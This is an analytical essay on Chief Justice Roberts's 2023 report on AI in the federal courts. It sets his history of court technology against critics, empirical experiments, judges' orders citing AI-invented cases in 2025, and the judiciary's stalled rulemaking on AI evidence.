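In the 2023 report, Roberts said that the lasting innovations let courts "lock in efficiency gains". The Supreme Court stopped hearing arguments by telephone but kept the turn-taking the justices had adopted to cope with it, and arguments now take longer. Monyak (2026) reported in *Roberts Hints at Changes to 'Too Long' Supreme Court Arguments* that Roberts told a conference of judges in May 2026 that arguments were "too long" and that the Court would have to look at the format over the summer. He added that he would not change it on his own.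 In early September he was still considering changes for the term that began on 5 October.

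## How the history shapes the report's view of AI

Roberts did not set out his view of AI as a formal argument, but the order of the 2023 report suggests one. Mintz's *AI Judges?*, a law firm's commentary, reads his remarks on AI as a continuation of the history before them. Reconstructed in steps, and not in Roberts's own words, the argument runs:

1. The federal courts adopted earlier tools later than most of society did, and gained from them.
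2. Those tools changed the courts' work but left the decisions to judges.
3. AI is the latest such tool.
4. So AI will change judging without replacing judges.

Roberts more or less said that the courts adopt technology late, writing that the judiciary had adapted to new technology as the rest of society had, "if not quite as quickly". Besides electronic filing and remote hearings, he cited software that helps lawyers search huge volumes of electronic evidence, and trial presentation software that had "radically changed" how jurors see evidence.

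Roberts expected AI to bring further gains, especially for people who cannot afford a lawyer. Anyone who wants a bankruptcy discharge, which cancels debts, must get it from a federal judge. An AI tool could tell that person which forms to use, how to fill them in and where to take them. He hoped such tools would "smooth out any mismatch between available resources and urgent needs".

*John Roberts' annual report for the Supreme Court* (Sherman, 2024) quotes the phrase "latest technological frontier", which places AI at the end of the series. Roberts concluded by predicting that human judges "will be around for a while" and, "with equal confidence", that AI would significantly affect judicial work, particularly in the trial courts. The first prediction is modest, but elsewhere in the report he made the stronger claim that machines "cannot fully replace key actors in court".

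Roberts also warned that AI might invade privacy and dehumanise the law, and wrote that any use of it "requires caution and humility". He mentioned hallucination, in which an AI system presents false content as fact, and the lawyers who had filed briefs citing cases that did not exist. Some scholars feared that lawyers who typed confidential information into an AI tool might lose the right to keep it secret. In criminal cases, software that predicts whether a defendant will flee or reoffend had raised concerns about bias and fair procedure. Roberts left the next steps to several Judicial Conference committees, including those on court administration, cybersecurity and the rules of procedure. That fits the slow, consultative approach to adopting technology he had defended in 2014.

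The history supports the prediction that AI will change the courts' work much better than it supports the prediction that judges will stay. Typewriters, photocopiers and electronic dockets left decisions to judges because they could not make them. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound in response to a request, can write a ruling complete with reasons, so a century of earlier machines is very little evidence about its effect on the judge's role. Roberts may have seen this difficulty, because he based his explanation of why judges would stay on the nature of judging rather than on the history.

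### Line calls, sentencing and appeals

Roberts's first example was tennis, where many tournaments, including the US Open, have replaced line judges with optical technology that can detect whether a 130-mile-an-hour serve was in. He wrote that such a call involves "no discretion" because the ball either hit the line or did not, whereas legal decisions "often involve gray areas".

This was a bold example, since the line judges lost their jobs. It helps Roberts only if judging is a different kind of work from calling lines, yet at his 2005 confirmation hearing, as Howe recalls, he compared judges to baseball umpires calling balls and strikes. If that were all judges did, a good enough camera could in principle do it. The word "often" also allows for exceptions, and some of what a judge decides is close to a line call, such as whether a party filed a motion before the deadline.

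Butterick objects to comparing electronic line calling with language models because the technologies differ. Engineers designed electronic line calling to do one task and to be factually correct. He argues that a language model produces text that sounds plausible, so it may be unreliable even when a legal question has a definite answer.

Later experiments by the law professor Eric Posner and his collaborators suggest that this was too pessimistic, at least for some questions. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes the results, which Posner presented in an April 2026 lecture. In one experiment, participants had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. In another, based on a war crimes case, the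 researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant was. This influenced the human judges slightly but had no effect on the AI models.

Posner does not conclude that the models would make better judges. Law students, like the models, tend to apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. People who think sympathy has no place in a ruling will see the same results as favouring AI.

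Roberts's next example, sentencing, suggests that he values the human response. Before sentencing, a defendant may address the court, and the judge has to decide whether the defendant's remorse is sincere. Roberts wrote that a lot can depend on "a shaking hand, a quivering voice" or a bead of sweat. This is not a very strong argument for judges' ability to detect sincerity, because psychologists have generally found that people are only slightly better than chance at detecting lies by watching someone. Butterick expects companies to sell AI lie detectors that claim to do better.

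Roberts added that most people still trust humans more than machines to draw the right inferences. He also cited studies of a "human-AI fairness gap", the public's view that human decisions are fairer than "whatever the machine spits out". Public opinion can change, and Roberts qualified this finding with "at least at present".

Roberts's last example was appeals. Appellate judges often decide whether a lower court abused its discretion, which depends on the facts of the case, or how the law should develop in a new area. Roberts thought that AI, which relies largely on existing information, could "inform but not make such decisions". Butterick agrees on this point, writing that if the United States legalised marijuana next week, every existing model would be out of date on the subject.

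That example is out of date, since a user can now give a model the new statute or have it search for one. Judges also rely on existing information when they follow precedent. The argument still holds as a point about authority, because someone has to choose how the law will develop, and people may reasonably want that person to be a judge they can hold responsible. Posner makes a similar argument about evenly balanced cases, in which he would rather have a person "flip the coin so we can argue about it". His reason would hold even if the machine were just as accurate.

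### Butterick's objections to the history

Butterick's main complaint was that Roberts looked through "the wrong end of the telescope". Roberts started with office automation, which led readers to picture AI in the hands of judges and their staff, who can think critically about its limits but are a tiny share of the people involved with the courts. Butterick expected most of the trouble to come from lawyers and litigants using mediocre AI to produce filings that mix truth and falsehood, which judges, clerks and opposing lawyers would have to check. He compared the result to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a computer system by flooding it with requests. He thought the burden would be greatest for the courts with the least money.

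Butterick was not neutral, since he was representing plaintiffs in lawsuits against AI companies at the time, but the objection is a good one. The photocopier also made it cheaper to send a court more paper, but somebody still had to write the original. Generative AI greatly reduces the work of writing a filing, while checking it takes about as much work as before. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a case from September 2026 in which a federal judge found fictitious citations and holdings in three filings. The judge barred the lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay the other side's costs, up to $10,000.

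Butterick is right that Roberts offered no defence against a flood of bad filings. Roberts treated the fake citations more as an embarrassment for the lawyers than as a burden on the courts. But he had noticed that trouble could come from outside the courts, since his example of hallucination was about lawyers. He also predicted that judges would have to change how they understand AI's role in the cases before them, and the committees he named include the one on rules of procedure.

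A related objection, from Butterick, is that Roberts described hallucination as a fault in one application, when it is a normal result of how language models work. The earlier machines in the history could garble or lose a judge's words, but they could not produce a fake precedent. "Caution and humility" is sensible advice for using language models, but it is hard to follow when a false citation looks exactly like a real one.

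Butterick also worries that people with "limited resources" will end up with a more limited kind of justice. If an AI tool gives someone damaging advice about a bankruptcy filing, it is unclear whether the court that recommended the tool, the company that made it or the person who used it should be responsible. The concern is fair, but many of these people would otherwise get no advice. Roberts was also making a fairly narrow claim about basic questions and forms.

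Roberts's history includes almost no failures, and his cautions do not make up for that. Readers cannot judge how often promising machines fail from a list of machines that almost all worked. Roberts relied on this history when he wrote that many AI applications "indisputably assist" the courts, a claim Butterick criticises for lacking examples or evidence.

Butterick was open to office automation, however. He suggested that AI could make a first guess at whether a filing follows court rules, whether a brief describes its cases accurately, how many jurors to summon and whether a judge has a conflict of interest. He wanted people to keep doing all the existing checks and feared that courts would gradually drop them to save money.

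### An invented citation in a court's own order

Butterick also predicted that within three years, a published court decision would contain an AI-invented citation that every human check had missed. He wrote that later readers would trust the citation because it came from a court, and that a made-up holding could become real law.

On 20 July 2025, about 19 months after the report, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal trial court in southern Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order (a short-term emergency order) against a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case and quoted phrases that do not appear in the law. It also cited sworn statements from four people who, in the appeals court's words, "may not even exist". The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later, and the court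 replaced the order with a corrected version.

Wingate (2025) wrote in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". The court had then posted an early draft by mistake, before his chambers' usual review. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight". By his account, the first order does not quite fulfil the prediction that errors would get past the checks, because the draft had not gone through them.

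The corrected version is a better match. It still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same July. The AI tool very likely invented the case, though the appeals court relied on Wingate's own explanation of how the errors arose. The order was public, but "published" can also mean that a court has designated an opinion as precedent. With those reservations, Butterick's prediction came true well over a year before its deadline.

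No later court relied on the invented case here, so the feared second stage did not follow. Wingate said he had removed the first order from public view partly so that nobody would cite it. The appeals judges were unimpressed and said they were "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the order to another filing. On 22 October 2026 they threw out the later injunction, which had blocked the law while the case continued, and ordered the court to give the case to another judge. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, notes that they also found misreadings of Supreme Court precedent and imposed no sanction.

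According to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, an appeals judge asked at the hearing whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not influenced the decision, a question nobody has to ask about a typing error.

Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew a faulty opinion in a securities case the same summer. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and Neals told the Senate that the draft's release was "human error", TribLive reported. He then banned his staff from using AI for research and drafting. Some other judges and law professors thought the courts would gain more by embracing AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

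As a more old-fashioned precaution, Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and has staff print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft.

Both judges blamed people rather than software, which fits Roberts's view of AI as a tool. Their cases fit his view of courts as late adopters much less well. The Supreme Court needed a proposal and an architect to install its pneumatic tubes, but a clerk or an intern can open a chatbot without asking anyone. Junior staff had put AI-generated text into federal court orders before the judiciary issued its first interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff.

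### From the word processor to the young lawyer

Roberts has kept his conclusion since 2023, but his comparisons have changed. At Georgetown in May 2025 he imagined an AI-generated opinion written in his own voice and called the prospect "a real brave new world", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chief Justice Roberts Says Court Criticism Shouldn’t Be Personal* (2025). He still thought a machine could not make a sensitive decision such as whether to send a defendant to jail.

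In one answer at Rice University in March 2026, Roberts compared AI first to a machine and then to a junior colleague. He again began with office equipment, recalling the first word processor he saw, as a law clerk in 1980. He then said that lawyers would hand research questions to AI. "AI will make mistakes, but so do young lawyers," the university quotes him as saying.

The second comparison is more useful because it treats AI as something whose work needs checking. It may still be too reassuring, since a young lawyer who misreads a case can usually explain the mistake, and one who invents a case risks a career. And if AI does the work of young lawyers, it is not much like the earlier tools in Roberts's history, so the report needs a stronger argument that AI will simply assist people.

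Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Needs Congress to Help on AI, Clarence Thomas Says* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor made the older comparison in April 2026, when she told law students in Alabama that if bad data goes into computers, "what comes out is bad results". Her warning about bias is reasonable, but it does not explain hallucination, since a model trained only on genuine cases can still invent one. A week later, Justice Clarence Thomas said of AI, "I don't even know what that is," and said that Congress should deal with some AI questions by legislation.

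Surveys suggest that most federal judges now use AI in some way, according to the account of Posner's lecture. One appellate judge openly asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, though it did not determine the outcome of the case.

Lawyers have tried more ambitious tests. In July 2025 Adam Unikowsky gave the AI model Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued at the Supreme Court and had it answer the questions the justices had asked. He concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) reports that the model sometimes missed the point of a question. The paper calls for a secure system, run by the judiciary, where judges could test the leading models.

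### The committees' work so far

Roberts's promise of committee study has produced advice and a stalled draft rule. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the judiciary's central support agency, told the Senate in a letter that a task force had sent interim guidance to all federal judges and court staff on 31 July 2025, 11 days after Wingate's order. The task force warned against letting AI decide cases, urged "extreme caution" on novel legal questions and told judges and staff to verify everything an AI tool produces. This advice is close to what Roberts wrote about discretion and new areas of law. But the guidance consists of suggestions, and it left open whether judges should disclose their use of AI. The agency also said it did not systematically track how often judges act against lawyers over AI errors.

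The draft evidence rule, Rule 707, would extend the existing test for expert testimony to a machine's output when no expert presents it, according to Law360. Under that test, set out in Rule 702, a court admits expert testimony only if it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The new rule would cover, for example, the output of software that analyses whether two works are similar enough to support a copyright claim.

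The judiciary published the draft in August 2025, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, called it too broad.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead for now. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), its members revised the text and planned to study it further alongside deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). They scheduled an October symposium on whether the courts needed either rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by the autumn officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

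Caution is defensible, because a rule written for the AI systems of 2025 could be out of date before it took effect. But Rule 707 would not have prevented the fake citations that Roberts warned about, or Wingate's order, because it doesn't cover lawyers' briefs or judges' drafts. Existing rules let judges punish lawyers for false filings. As of October 2025, the committees on civil, criminal, appellate and bankruptcy procedure had no AI proposals before them.
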